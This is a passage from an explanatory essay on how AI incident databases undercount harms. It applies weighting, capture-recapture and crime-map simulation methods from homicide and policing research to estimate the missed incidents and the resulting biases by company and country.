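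The press also loses interest in familiar failures. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped the reports in AIID by topic and year. Reports of robot accidents formed one of the most prominent groups between 2015 and 2018, then declined sharply, while reports on self-driving cars kept growing. The authors interpreted this as a shift in journalists' attention. They are probably right, since robots did not become rare after 2018, but they had no separate count of robot accidents, which official records of workplace injuries could provide.

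The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. Some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some a share that rises and falls. A theme's share can shrink even when the number of reports on it grows. If reports on privacy rise from 100 to 150 while reports on all themes rise from 1,000 to 3,000, privacy's share halves from 10% to 5%.

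### The countries, companies and contributors behind the entries

The databases are more lopsided than the press because their contributors select from incidents that journalists have already selected. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined AIAAIC and AIID as they stood in May 2024. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 46.9% concerned the United States alone, compared with 6.5% for Britain, 5.9% for China, 2.3% for India and 2.0% for Canada. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so the United States had roughly 80 times as many incidents per person in the database.

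Some of that gap must be real, because Americans adopted many AI products early and several of the largest developers are American. But it would be surprising if the average American had 80 times as many harmful encounters with AI as the average Indian. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from reporting.

AIID had no country field at the time, but it named the organizations that deployed each system. Of its 657 incidents, Tesla accounted for 39, Facebook 36, Google 28, Amazon 21 and OpenAI 20. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined a later copy with 962 incidents and found that 16 large technology companies had built or deployed the systems in 35% of them. The same companies accounted for 68% of the incidents in which one organization had both built and deployed the system. The researchers also counted 41 Tesla crashes.

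These companies have so many users that we would expect them to account for a large share of incidents even if their products were safer than average. They are also famous, so editors are more likely to cover their failures. A crash involving Tesla's driver assistance gets more national coverage than the same crash would with a less famous brand. Each company's share of recorded incidents therefore reflects how much its products are used and how likely its incidents are to enter the database, as well as how safe the products are.

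AIID's sources are as concentrated as the companies in it. Agarwal and Nene found that *The Guardian* supplied 143 reports, more than any other outlet, followed by *The Verge*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *Wired*. The eight largest sources were all American or British.

A few people make most of the submissions to AIID. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Lead editor Daniel Atherton sent more than half of all submissions, while the other named contributors averaged about 13 each. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene credited Atherton with 23% of incidents. Incidents and submissions are different units, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the database now depends more on one person than it did then.

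Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspected that the number partly reflected the interests of the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. One prolific submitter told the researchers that a search for more articles on an incident stops when new ones add nothing interesting or the submitter runs out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is therefore a poor measure of how much press coverage it received.

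### Why slow harms go missing

A homicide has a date, a place and a victim, and a news story needs all three. Many harms from AI have none of these. For example, a student who relies on a chatbot for three years may become worse at reasoning, but the decline would have no specific date, and probably no one could prove it.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC that involved generative AI, or systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it should be sudden, so the databases tend to leave out harms that build up gradually. Of the 499 incidents, 198 involved malicious use, such as deepfake scams, and only three involved the resources that AI consumes, including energy.

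Journalists evidently do write about slow economic and environmental harms. In the figures from Allaham and colleagues, socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category in American coverage, appearing in 37.3% of articles, though the category is broad and some of the articles concern harms that may never happen. Much of the loss seems to happen after publication, when an editor or a model searches an article about electricity use or falling wages for a specific event and doesn't find one, so reading more newspapers would not fix it.

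Limited press coverage is part of the problem for other slow harms. Excessive reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human control over decisions together formed the least covered category in the six countries, at 9.3% of articles. Li and colleagues suggest that databases also under-report the secret use of AI at work and in universities, because the people who do it have good reason to hide it. They expect the same of faults that companies find and fix before release.

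Slow harms sometimes enter a database after a sudden event, such as a court ruling, a regulator's report, or the publication of a journalist's months-long investigation, as happened with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The entry records the harm, but the timing of the news depends on that event, and the cases that get this far are those with a determined lawyer or reporter. Mengesha and colleagues put bias cases that reach the courts in their middle group for likelihood of inclusion, well above cases that nobody pursues.

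The same thing happens with routine errors. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a school near Baltimore where a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. That error became an incident, but if a guard had looked at the screen and dismissed the alarm, it would probably have gone unreported, although the software had made the same mistake. Counting only the handcuffings would show how many false alarms lead to serious harm, but not how many the system raises.

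### A test with driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best chance of repeating the homicide studies for AI. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve automated driving. They must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash met one of several criteria, which include a death, a hospital visit, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment, a vehicle tow, or a specified level of property damage. Companies must report these crashes whether or not the news covers them, so the reports come close to a complete register.

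Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which caused property damage rather than injuries. They did not compare these figures with the number of crashes in AIID or AIM, and no one else seems to have published such a comparison.

AIID has too few entries to cover these crashes well. Companies reported 1,558 crashes over the two years, while in mid-2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents of every kind, from every year. The real number of crashes is somewhat lower than 1,558, because two companies sometimes report the same one, but most AIID entries have nothing to do with cars.

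A company's prominence in the news may also affect how many of its incidents enter the AIID. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, accounts for 68% of the crash reports that Mengesha and colleagues examined. Yet it was not among the seven deployers with the most AIID incidents in May 2024, when its rival Cruise had 12. Cruise had been in the news for months after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The comparison is rough because the crash reports and the AIID count cover different periods.

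A proper test would start from one year's crash reports. Researchers would merge reports of the same crash and sort the crashes by severity. They would then collect every AIID and AIM entry about a self-driving vehicle in the United States from that year and the next, since some articles appear late. Two people working separately would match entries to crashes by date, city, company and circumstances. They would set aside entries about events the order doesn't cover, such as a driverless car blocking a fire engine without touching it.

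The search for entries could be partly automated. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find AIID entries about injuries from autonomous vehicles, and it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The study compared only a few raters, so people would still need to check the model's results. Matching each entry to a particular crash would be a separate task.

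If 20 of the 1,021 crashes from 2025 appeared in AIID, the inclusion probability would be 2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.0%. Separate figures by severity (death, injury or minor damage), company and city would be more useful. Any AIID entries about reportable crashes that are missing from the filings would also show that the register has gaps.

Any figure from this test would probably overstate news coverage of other kinds of AI failure. Chen and colleagues found a clear group of self-driving car reports in every period they examined, so the press has followed this subject for years. The order also makes crashes easier to report on because journalists can read the published filings, whereas nobody has to file a report when a hiring tool rejects the wrong candidate.

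### Weighting by stratum

If researchers had such matches, they could use them to correct the database where no register exists. They would divide crashes into groups, which statisticians call *strata*, and apply inverse-probability weighting with a separate inclusion probability for each group. The figures in this example are invented:

| Severity | Crashes in the register | Crashes in the database | Inclusion probability | Weight |
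|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 900 | 9 | 1% | 100 |
| Minor injury | 90 | 9 | 10% | 10 |
| Serious injury or death | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.25 |

The database holds 26 crashes, of which eight, or 31%, are serious, compared with only 1% in the register. If the database records 12 crashes with property damage only, nine with minor injuries and eight serious ones the following year, applying the weights for each severity gives 1,200 + 90 + 10, or 1,300 crashes. A single weight for all crashes would be 1,000 ÷ 26, or about 38.5, and would give only about 1,115. It would miss most of the increase because the extra crashes all involved property damage only, the kind most likely to be missing from the database.

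The estimate of 1,200 is still rough, with a standard error of about 530. It depends mainly on the 12 minor crashes and on a weight based on nine, and both numbers could easily have been a few higher or lower by chance. More strata would make the weights fit better but leave fewer entries in each. Three levels of severity, five companies and four cities would make 60 strata for 26 crashes.

The weights also have to be accurate for places and years other than the ones used to estimate them. If journalists lose interest in minor crashes and the inclusion probability for property damage falls from 1% to 0.5%, the 12 entries represent 2,400 crashes, but the old weight gives an estimate of 1,200. Using American weights for another country is even riskier, because the local press may cover driverless cars differently and contributors who read only English may never see its reports. Yet analysts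 need the weights most in countries without a register, since the US register already provides the count.

Weighting cannot restore a kind of event that the database has never recorded. Suppose the register in the example also listed 200 crashes with property damage on rural roads, none of which reached the database. Their weight would be 200 divided by zero, which is undefined. Statisticians often deal with an empty stratum by merging it with a similar one. Merging the rural crashes with the 900 others that caused only property damage gives 1,100 crashes and nine entries, or a weight of about 122. The total is then correct for that year. But if rural crashes double to 400 the next year and the others stay the same, the database still gains nine entries and the estimate stays at 1,100, although there were 1,300 crashes.

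In this example, an analyst can at least see from the register that rural crashes are missing. Slow harms usually have no register either, so an analyst cannot calculate a weight and may not know that the stratum exists.

### Searching in local languages

Wider searching could fill some of the empty strata. Richards and colleagues say that AIID's reports are almost exclusively in English and that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, some contributors now use keyword alerts, language models and Google Translate to find and read foreign articles. Machine translation has made it much easier to search systematically in Hindi, Portuguese or Indonesian than it was when AIID began.

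Automated searching produces more entries. Jiao and colleagues assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. AIM contributed 24 times as many as AIID, although it is only about ten times as large. These figures overstate the difference in coverage by an unknown amount, because AIM also includes hazards and because the researchers removed duplicates, so a case in both databases may count only toward AIM.

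A search in local languages can add only the failures that the local press reports. Suppose that AI systems harm 5,000 people in India in a year, in separate incidents. English-language newspapers report 20 of these and Hindi newspapers report another 100. If contributors catch ten of the English reports and none of the Hindi ones, the database holds 0.2% of the incidents. A new search that catches 60 of the Hindi reports would increase the number of entries sevenfold, to 70, or 1.4% of the incidents. Some of the new entries may describe kinds of failure that are new to the database. But even a search that caught every report in both languages would find only 120 of the 5,000 incidents.

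The homicide studies suggest that the local press would have its own biases. Reporters in Los Angeles and Chicago shared a city and a language with most of the victims, and the police could tell them about every death. They still gave less coverage to people killed in poorer, Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Hindi newspapers may likewise prefer stories about deepfakes of film stars to stories about farm workers who lost food aid because of an algorithm. Searching in Hindi would reduce the gap in coverage between India and the United States, but it might do little to reduce the gap between rich and poor Indians.

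A new search also makes yearly counts harder to compare. In the example, India's total would rise from 10 to 70 in the year the search began, even if AI had become no more harmful. Editors could avoid this false increase by searching earlier years of the same newspapers. They could also record each entry's source language and how they found it, so that analysts could leave out the new sources when comparing years. Editors would also need to check more carefully for duplicates, since a Hindi and an English article may spell the same name differently.

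Before committing to a permanent search, a database's editors could choose 50 days at random, search one country's main newspapers for those days in the local language, and count the qualifying incidents that were not yet in the database. If they found 25, a full year would yield about 180. If they found none, they would know that the local press rarely reports such incidents, and that they should look instead in court records, complaints to regulators or surveys of the people affected.

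## Estimating missed events from the overlap between lists

Weighting requires a register, and most kinds of AI incident have none. *Capture–recapture* requires only two incomplete lists drawn from the same set of events. It uses the number of events that appear on both lists to estimate how many appear on neither. Ecologists use it to estimate wild animal populations, for example by tagging some fish, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has tags. Human rights researchers use it to estimate how many killings nobody documented.

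### From two lists to a total

Suppose list A holds 400 events, list B holds 300, and 120 events are on both. B then contains 30% of the events on A. If being on A makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on B, B should also contain about 30% of all events. Since B holds 300 events, the total is about 1,000.

The statisticians Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, derive the formula from probabilities. If *N* events happened, the chance of being on A is 400/*N* and the chance of being on B is 300/*N*. When the lists are independent, the chance of being on both is the product of the two, which should equal the observed 120/*N*. Solving for *N* gives:

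**estimated total = events on A × events on B ÷ events on both**

The two lists together hold 580 different events, so about 420 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 885 to 1,115.

Independence is the assumption that most often fails. If events on list A are more likely than others to be on list B, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. This happens when the compilers share some sources, or when both hear mainly about prominent victims. If two human rights groups work in different regions, their lists will have few cases in common and the estimate will be too high.

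The formula also assumes that every event has the same chance of being on a given list. A killing in a busy street is likely to be on both lists, while one in a remote village is likely to be on neither, which makes the lists dependent even if they are compiled separately. However, only one of the lists has to meet this condition. If B were a random sample of all events, it would contain the same share of A's events as of any others, however biased A was.

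The analyst must also match events correctly. Overlooking 20 of the 120 shared events raises the estimate from 1,000 to 1,200. The lists need a common definition as well, because adding 100 entries to A that B's editors would never accept raises the estimate from 1,000 to 1,250. Finally, the population must be closed, meaning both lists cover the same place and period. Suppose 1,000 events happen every year, A covers 2025, and B covers the 12 months from July 2025. The lists will share only about 60 events, and the formula will give an estimate of 2,000, although only 1,500 events happened in the 18 months the lists span.

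A third list allows analysts to measure some of the dependence. Suppose that, of the events on list C, 60 are on both A and B, 30 only on A, 20 only on B, and 30 on neither. The *odds ratio* is 60 × 30 ÷ (30 × 20), or 3, whereas independent lists would give 1. The analyst then assumes that the same ratio holds for events that are not on C:

**missing events = odds ratio × only on A × only on B ÷ on both**

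If 60 of the events outside C are only on A, 40 are only on B and 40 are on both, the estimated number of missing events is 60 with an odds ratio of 1 between A and B, and 180 with an odds ratio of 3. Log-linear models adjust for dependence between every pair of lists at once. With only three lists, however, researchers cannot tell from the data whether A and B are as dependent outside C as within it. Events that had no chance of reaching any list will be missed however many lists are used.

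### Killings by American police

The Bureau of Justice Statistics tried to list every death during an arrest. Its Arrest-Related Deaths program relied on state coordinators, and by 2011 those in 26 states found cases solely through the media. The Bureau hired the research institute RTI International to check how complete the list was. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015) compared the killings by police that the program recorded for 2003 to 2009 and 2011 with those in the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports, which police forces submit voluntarily.

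The two files shared no victim identifier, so the researchers matched victims by probability. They considered only pairs with the same police agency, sex and year. They accepted a pair as the same person if race also agreed, the dates were within 30 days and the ages were within five years. For less similar pairs, they drew matches at random, with closer pairs more likely to be matched, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The estimated coverage varied by less than two percentage points between runs. Errors in the agency codes could still have hidden real matches, and the researchers could not tell how many.

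*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared death certificates with The Counted, a list of people killed by police that *The Guardian* built by searching local news. The list had 1,146 deaths for 2015. The researchers removed 60 that fell outside the official definition, including 27 people struck by vehicles and six victims of domestic violence by officers. They sent the remaining 1,086 names to the national death index and found 991 of them. They assumed that death certificates identified the other 95 as police killings at the same rate as the 991.

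| | Arrest-Related Deaths (first list) and FBI reports (second list), 2003–09 and 2011 | The Counted (first list) and death certificates (second list), 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the first list | 1,939 | 599 |
| Only on the second list | 1,704 | 36 |
| On both | 1,681 | 487 |
| Estimated to be on neither | 2,103 | 44 |
| Estimated total | 7,427 | 1,166 |
| Coverage of the first list | 48.7% | 93.1% |
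| Coverage of the second list | 46% | 44.9% |

The simple formula gives about 7,290 deaths when applied to the totals in the first column. RTI's figure is slightly higher because the researchers made a separate estimate for each group of victims by age and race and added the results. They put the Arrest-Related Deaths program's coverage at between 47.3% and 50.2% (95% interval), assuming that agencies absent from both lists had killed nobody. When they assumed instead that those agencies resembled the others, the total rose to 9,937 and coverage fell to 36.4%, with an interval of 34.5% to 38.4%. The two intervals are almost nine percentage points apart, so the choice of assumption affected the estimate far more than chance did.

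In the second study, the interval for the total number of deaths is 1,153 to 1,184. The Counted covered between 91.7% and 94.2% of them, and death certificates covered between 44.2% and 45.4%, so the list compiled from news was about twice as complete as the official one. Certificates often did not mention the police, and officials coded nearly half of the matched deaths as ordinary assaults. The Bureau's program also improved once its staff began searching the web for cases. According to Banks, Couzens and Planty's *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, the program received 689 reports of killings in 2011, compared with an average of 406 a year before 2009.

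### The dispute over dependence

Lum and Ball, who work for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that RTI's two lists were probably not independent. Journalists are more likely to report the killing of a prominent person, and the police may also be more likely to record it for the FBI. The lists may also have drawn on some of the same official sources. Their *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* called the resulting average of 928 killings a year a bare minimum.

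To estimate the size of the error, Lum and Ball used records of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three to five lists and could measure the dependence between them. Most pairs of lists were positively dependent, from 68% of pairs in Syria to 93% in Kosovo. Applying those levels of dependence to the American data gave a total of about 10,000 killings, with 47% on neither list instead of 28%. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. The range is wide, however. In *How many police homicides in the US?*, Ball and Lum consider Colombia the closest comparison, and the middle half of the Colombian values gives totals from 7,931 to 13,965.

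RTI and the Bureau largely accepted the objection. In its original report, RTI had argued that officials who reported a death to one program might be either more or less likely to report it to the other, so any resulting bias would be small. But it also warned that differences in visibility would make coverage look too high, and it treated 49% as an upper limit. The Bureau conceded in its later report that the lists were not independent, because some state coordinators used the same reporting channels as the FBI. This hardly mattered for the Bureau's purpose, which was to learn whether the program was close to a full count, because even the upper limit was only about half of the deaths.

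Feldman and colleagues tested how dependence between the lists could change their estimate and got a maximum of 1,233 deaths, which would lower The Counted's coverage to 88.1%. They used a value of 0.93, which they describe as the highest correlation that Lum and Ball reported. They seem to have misread Lum and Ball's paper, where 0.93 is the share of list pairs in Kosovo that were positively dependent, not the strength of the dependence. In Feldman and colleagues' calculation, 0.93 is equivalent to an odds ratio of 2.5, which is close to Lum and Ball's central value and well below their highest. An odds ratio of 4.4, from the upper end of the Colombian range above, would give about 1,320 deaths and coverage of about 82%.

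Even then, The Counted would be far more complete than the death certificates. The result changes little under any correction because The Counted already included 487 of the 523 deaths that certificates attributed to police, leaving only 36 to scale up. The estimate could still miss deaths that neither source could have recorded. Both sources depend partly on what the police disclose, to reporters for The Counted and to coroners for the certificates, so a force that concealed its role could keep a death off both lists.

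Definitions caused trouble too. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* extended the comparison between news-based lists and death certificates to four decades and concluded that certificates had misclassified more than 17,000 killings. The criminologist Justin Nix, quoted in KQED's *More Than 17,000 Deaths Caused by Police Have Been Misclassified Since 1980*, had reservations because news-based lists sometimes include domestic violence by off-duty officers. Unless researchers remove them, as Feldman and colleagues did, these cases look like deaths that the certificates missed.

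### Three AI databases and the same news

No one seems to have published a count of the incidents that AIID, AIM and AIAAIC share, or a capture–recapture estimate of AI incidents. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates when they combined child-related incidents from all three databases, but don't report how many they found. The closest work is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to incomplete logs of what AI agents did.

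An estimate from the three databases would probably be far too low, because they draw on much the same news. Suppose that 1,000 AI incidents happen and only 600 are newsworthy. List A includes 400 of the 600, and list B independently includes 300. B has half of the newsworthy incidents, so it should include about half of A's, or 200. The formula then gives 400 × 300 ÷ 200, or 600, which is the number of newsworthy incidents and leaves out the other 400. The 95% interval, about 565 to 635, is also much narrower than it would be if lists of the same sizes were drawn independently from all 1,000 incidents, which makes the low estimate look misleadingly precise.

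Applying the odds ratio of 2.4 from the police studies would recover only part of the difference. It raises the estimate to 740, but the true ratio in this example is 5. Adding a third news-based list doesn't help. If list C independently takes 360 of the 600 newsworthy incidents, A and B look perfectly independent among the incidents on C, and the log-linear model again gives 600. AIID, AIM and AIAAIC could therefore give similar totals that are all wrong in the same way. According to Feldman and colleagues, earlier analyses found nearly identical cases in three news-based lists of police killings: The Counted, *The Washington Post*'s database and Fatal Encounters. It took a source outside the news to show that this agreement reflected good coverage.

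A's editors could still infer from the figure of 600 that they had found about two-thirds of the incidents discoverable through a news search, which could help them decide whether to search more.

The databases also exchange entries. Agarwal and Nene found that in May 2024, AIAAIC was the named submitter of 25 of AIID's 657 incidents (4%). Copying lowers the estimate even though it improves coverage. In the first example, if B's editors added 60 entries from A, B would grow from 300 to 360 events and the overlap from 120 to 180, so the estimate would drop from 1,000 to 800. If editors recorded where they first learned of each incident, analysts could exclude copied entries.

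Differences in definition push the estimate up. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 incidents affecting American workers in AIM, from January 2023 to August 2024, and 57 labour-related incidents in AIID, from all years and countries. AIM's software had labelled 35% of its 600 as future threats, while Ledford had excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. If the two sets shared 19 incidents, the formula would give 1,800, but removing the 210 future threats would reduce it to 1,170. RTI could call its estimate of police killings a minimum. An estimate from the AI databases as they stand, however, could be too low because of shared news or too high because of mismatched definitions, and nobody could tell which error was larger.

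Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. For chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues had only six individual cases from AIID and three from AIM. They call the results of the two databases "similar but not identical" but don't give the overlap. The formula would give a total of nine cases if the databases shared two, and 18 if they shared one. If they shared none, it couldn't give an estimate.

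### Pairs of sources that might work

Court filings and user complaints are more promising because neither depends on a journalist taking an interest. Agarwal and Nene describe the AI Litigation Database, which tracks lawsuits from the first complaint to the verdict. Regulators and consumer agencies hold complaints from people who never go to court. The two sources are unlikely to be fully independent. Someone angry enough to complain may also be more likely to sue, which would make the estimate too low. However, a complaint that leads to a refund may prevent a lawsuit, which would make the estimate too high. A third source, such as insurance claims, could help measure this dependence.

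Matching complaints with other records, such as lawsuits, would require access to names. Feldman and colleagues matched deaths using each person's name, approximate year of birth, and date and state of death. Complaints usually reach the public without names, if at all, so a regulator or statistics office would have to do the matching confidentially. It would also need the date of the harm, because a lawsuit may follow a complaint by years. Public AI databases provide much less information for matching. Agarwal and Nene found only six fields common to AIID and AIAAIC: an identification number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Each database assigns its own identification numbers, so they can't be used to link entries.

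Software could suggest likely matches. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) develops a way to automatically link new reports to existing AIID incidents with similar content, which editors otherwise do by hand. But similar content doesn't prove that two reports describe the same event. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to two people, their accounts may be almost identical, and treating them as one case would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A person would need to check names and dates before accepting each match.

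The choice of unit also matters, because a complaint usually concerns one person, while a class action may represent thousands. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem by estimating both incidents and deaths, separately for each stratum. A study of AI harm could likewise estimate how many systems were faulty and how many people they harmed.

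Suppose a regulator has 500 complaints about banks whose software wrongly froze customers' accounts, courts have 200 lawsuits about the same problem, and ten customers appear in both. The estimated total is 10,000 affected customers, but with so few matches the 95% interval runs from about 5,400 to 21,000. If matching had found only seven of those ten customers, the estimate would rise to about 14,300.

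This comparison would work for frozen accounts, which customers notice, but not for biased credit decisions. Applicants who never suspect bias are on neither list, so an estimate based on the overlap would miss them.

A random sample could find missed events, because it gives every case the same chance of selection. A chatbot company could draw conversations at random and ask medical reviewers to identify those with dangerous advice, whether or not the user had noticed. If the reviewers found 200 such conversations and four of them had led to a complaint, complaints would cover about 2% of dangerous conversations. If the company had received 3,000 complaints about dangerous advice over the same period, the estimate would be 150,000 dangerous conversations. With only four matches, the interval would run from about 59,000 to 550,000, so the company would need to review a much larger sample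 to get a useful figure. It would also have to let the reviewers read private conversations, and outsiders would need a way to check that the sample was random.

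## Simulations of biased crime maps, and AI incident rankings by company or country

Many people use crime maps or incident databases to make comparisons, which don't require a total. A police chief wants to know which district has the most crime, and a regulator may want to know which company's products do the most harm. Missing events don't affect such a comparison if the same share is missing for every district or company. Criminologists have used simulations to study how much that share varies, because the true number of crimes is known in a simulated city but not in a real one.

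### A simulated Manchester

Police forces increasingly map crime by street or even by address, because a few places account for much of it. In a 1988 study of Boston, half of all calls to the police came from 2.6% of addresses. *The accuracy of crime statistics* (Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton, 2022) examined whether such detailed maps are less accurate than coarse ones.

The researchers first created 503,127 artificial residents of Manchester. The 2011 census divides the city into 1,530 output areas of about 125 households each, and the artificial residents of each area matched its real population in age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, marital status and country of birth. They also gave each area its official deprivation score.

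Next, they simulated the crimes that these residents suffered. Using 46,031 interviews from the 2011/12 Crime Survey for England and Wales, they estimated how the number of crimes a person suffers depends on the same characteristics, with separate models for vehicle crime, crime against homes, other theft and violence. In the violence model, the expected number of crimes falls by about 4% with each year of age and is 58% lower for married people.

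Finally, they used the 14,758 crimes in the survey to estimate the chance that the police learn of a crime. For violence, the odds of the police learning of it were 23% lower if the victim was male. They then used these chances to randomly select which simulated crimes the police knew about. After removing crimes more than 15 minutes' walk from the victim's home, they had 452,604 crimes to map.

The police did not know about 62.2% of them. That average was the same at every map scale, but the variation between areas was not:

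| Map unit | Areas | Average crimes per area | Unknown share, lowest to highest | Standard deviation | Standard deviation from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output areas | 1,530 | 296 | 48.7–74.1% | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Lower-layer areas | 282 | 1,605 | 57.2–65.9% | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Middle-layer areas | 57 | 7,940 | 60.7–64.6% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Wards | 32 | 14,144 | 61.3–63.5% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

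The police knew about 51.3% of crimes in one output area and 25.9% in another. If both areas had the same amount of crime, a map of police records would show about twice as much in the first. The same comparison between the two most different wards would be off by only about 6%.

Buil-Gil and colleagues say the pattern arises because people within small areas are similar. One output area may consist mostly of young men who rarely call the police, while a ward also includes many people who call readily. But chance seems to matter more in their simulation. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows the variation expected if every crime had the same 37.8% chance of reaching the police. For output areas, chance accounts for about 70% of the variance.

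Chance has an even larger effect on rarer crimes. For thefts other than burglary and vehicle crime, the police knew about every case in one output area and none in another. If an area had only five such thefts, and the police had the average 36% chance of learning about each one, they would miss all five about 11% of the time. A mapmaker can reduce this random error by combining several years of data, but that doesn't help where residents consistently avoid the police.

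Real differences in reporting between areas are probably larger than in the simulation, where they depend only on deprivation and the residents' census characteristics. A neighbourhood that distrusts the police because of a local scandal would have about the same simulated reporting rate as any other with a similar population. The simulated city also only loosely resembles the real one. Across the 282 lower-layer areas, the rank correlation between simulated and actual police-recorded crime was 0.41 overall and 0.12 for vehicle crime. One reason is that the simulation omits crimes against commuters and visitors, which are common in the city centre.

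### Companies and countries as small areas

A table of AI incidents by company, country and type of harm is like a crime map with very small areas. Dividing AIID's 1,460 incidents among 50 companies, 20 countries and seven types of harm would create 7,000 cells, with about one incident for every five cells. By comparison, the average output area in the simulation had 296 crimes.

Combining cells reduces the effect of chance, but it may remove less bias in AI incident data than it did in Manchester. Manchester's wards gave similar results because each contained a similar mix of people, whereas countries and companies differ in their mix of visible and hidden incidents. Contributors who read only English may overlook incidents from all over India, so adding up the Indian states would not correct the national total.

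Suppose that firm A has 50 recorded incidents and firm B has 20, and that people use their products equally often. Rearranging the formula for expected entries gives each firm's rate of harm:

**harm rate = recorded incidents ÷ (exposure × inclusion probability)**

B caused more incidents than A if its inclusion probability is less than 40% (20 ÷ 50) of A's. For example, if the database captures 10% of A's incidents and 3% of B's, A's 50 recorded incidents imply a total of about 500, and B's 20 imply about 667. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an analyst doesn't need to know either one.

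Chance adds uncertainty. The table shows how the comparison changes with B's relative inclusion probability, assuming that incidents occur independently:

| B's inclusion probability as a share of A's | A's harm rate relative to B's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 1.5–4.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.9–2.5 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.6–1.7 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.3–0.8 |

The threshold depends on how much people use each firm's products. If people use B's products half as much as A's, B is more harmful per use when its incidents are less than 80% as likely as A's to be included in the database.

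The same calculation works for countries. AIAAIC lists roughly 80 times as many incidents per person for the United States as for India. If Americans used AI five times as much per person, the gap in recorded incidents per use would be about 16-fold. Harm per use would then be higher in India if an Indian incident were less than one-sixteenth as likely to enter the database as an American one. Nobody has measured that ratio, but one-sixteenth is not obviously too low for a database that relies on English-language news.

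### Crimes without a location and incidents without a company

Some recorded crimes never appear on a map because the address is missing or the software can't find it. Ratcliffe (2004), in *Geocoding crime and a first estimate of a minimum acceptable hit rate*, investigated how many crimes can be missing before the map becomes misleading. He repeatedly deleted crimes at random from mapped data for New South Wales and compared the results with the full map. He estimated that mapmakers need to locate at least 85% of crimes.

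In *Minimum geocoding match rates*, Andresen, Malleson and Steenbeek (2020) extended the test to several cities and countries. They found that the minimum match rate depends on the number and size of the areas, so 85% is not a universal standard.

Both tests assume that the missing crimes are a random selection. If two districts each have 100 crimes and the software locates all of them in one district but only 70 in the other, the overall share located is exactly 85%, yet the first district appears to have 43% more crime. *Address matching bias* shows with three small datasets that assumptions built into popular mapping software cause systematic gaps of this kind. It recommends that every crime map report the share of crimes located, the software settings and an examination of the missing cases.

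An incident record with no company named is like a crime record with no address. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into a set of 9,001 incidents and used language models to identify the organizations that had provided or deployed each AI system. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use, such as scams, 1,706 had no named provider or deployer, so only 55% could appear in a ranking of companies.

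These gaps are unlikely to be random. A fraud victim rarely learns which company's software produced a cloned voice, while anyone at the scene of a Tesla crash can see the make of the car. A ranking of companies will therefore tend to give too much weight to crashes and too little to scams.

When a source doesn't identify a system's developer, Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors not to infer from the system's style, or from how widely people use a company's products, that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google developed it. Editors may enter a general class, such as "chatbot developers", if the source supports it. This makes the company field less complete, but guessing would be worse for a ranking, because editors would assign most of the unidentified cases to companies that already have many entries.

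Company counts also depend on whether editors count related organizations separately or together. In AIID's May 2024 counts, Tesla was three incidents ahead of Facebook. If the database had also listed four incidents under Instagram that were not already listed under Facebook, combining Facebook and Instagram would have put their shared owner ahead of Tesla. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging records can change a company's count without any new incident, and they advise researchers to note the date they downloaded the data.

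### Comparing shares instead of counts

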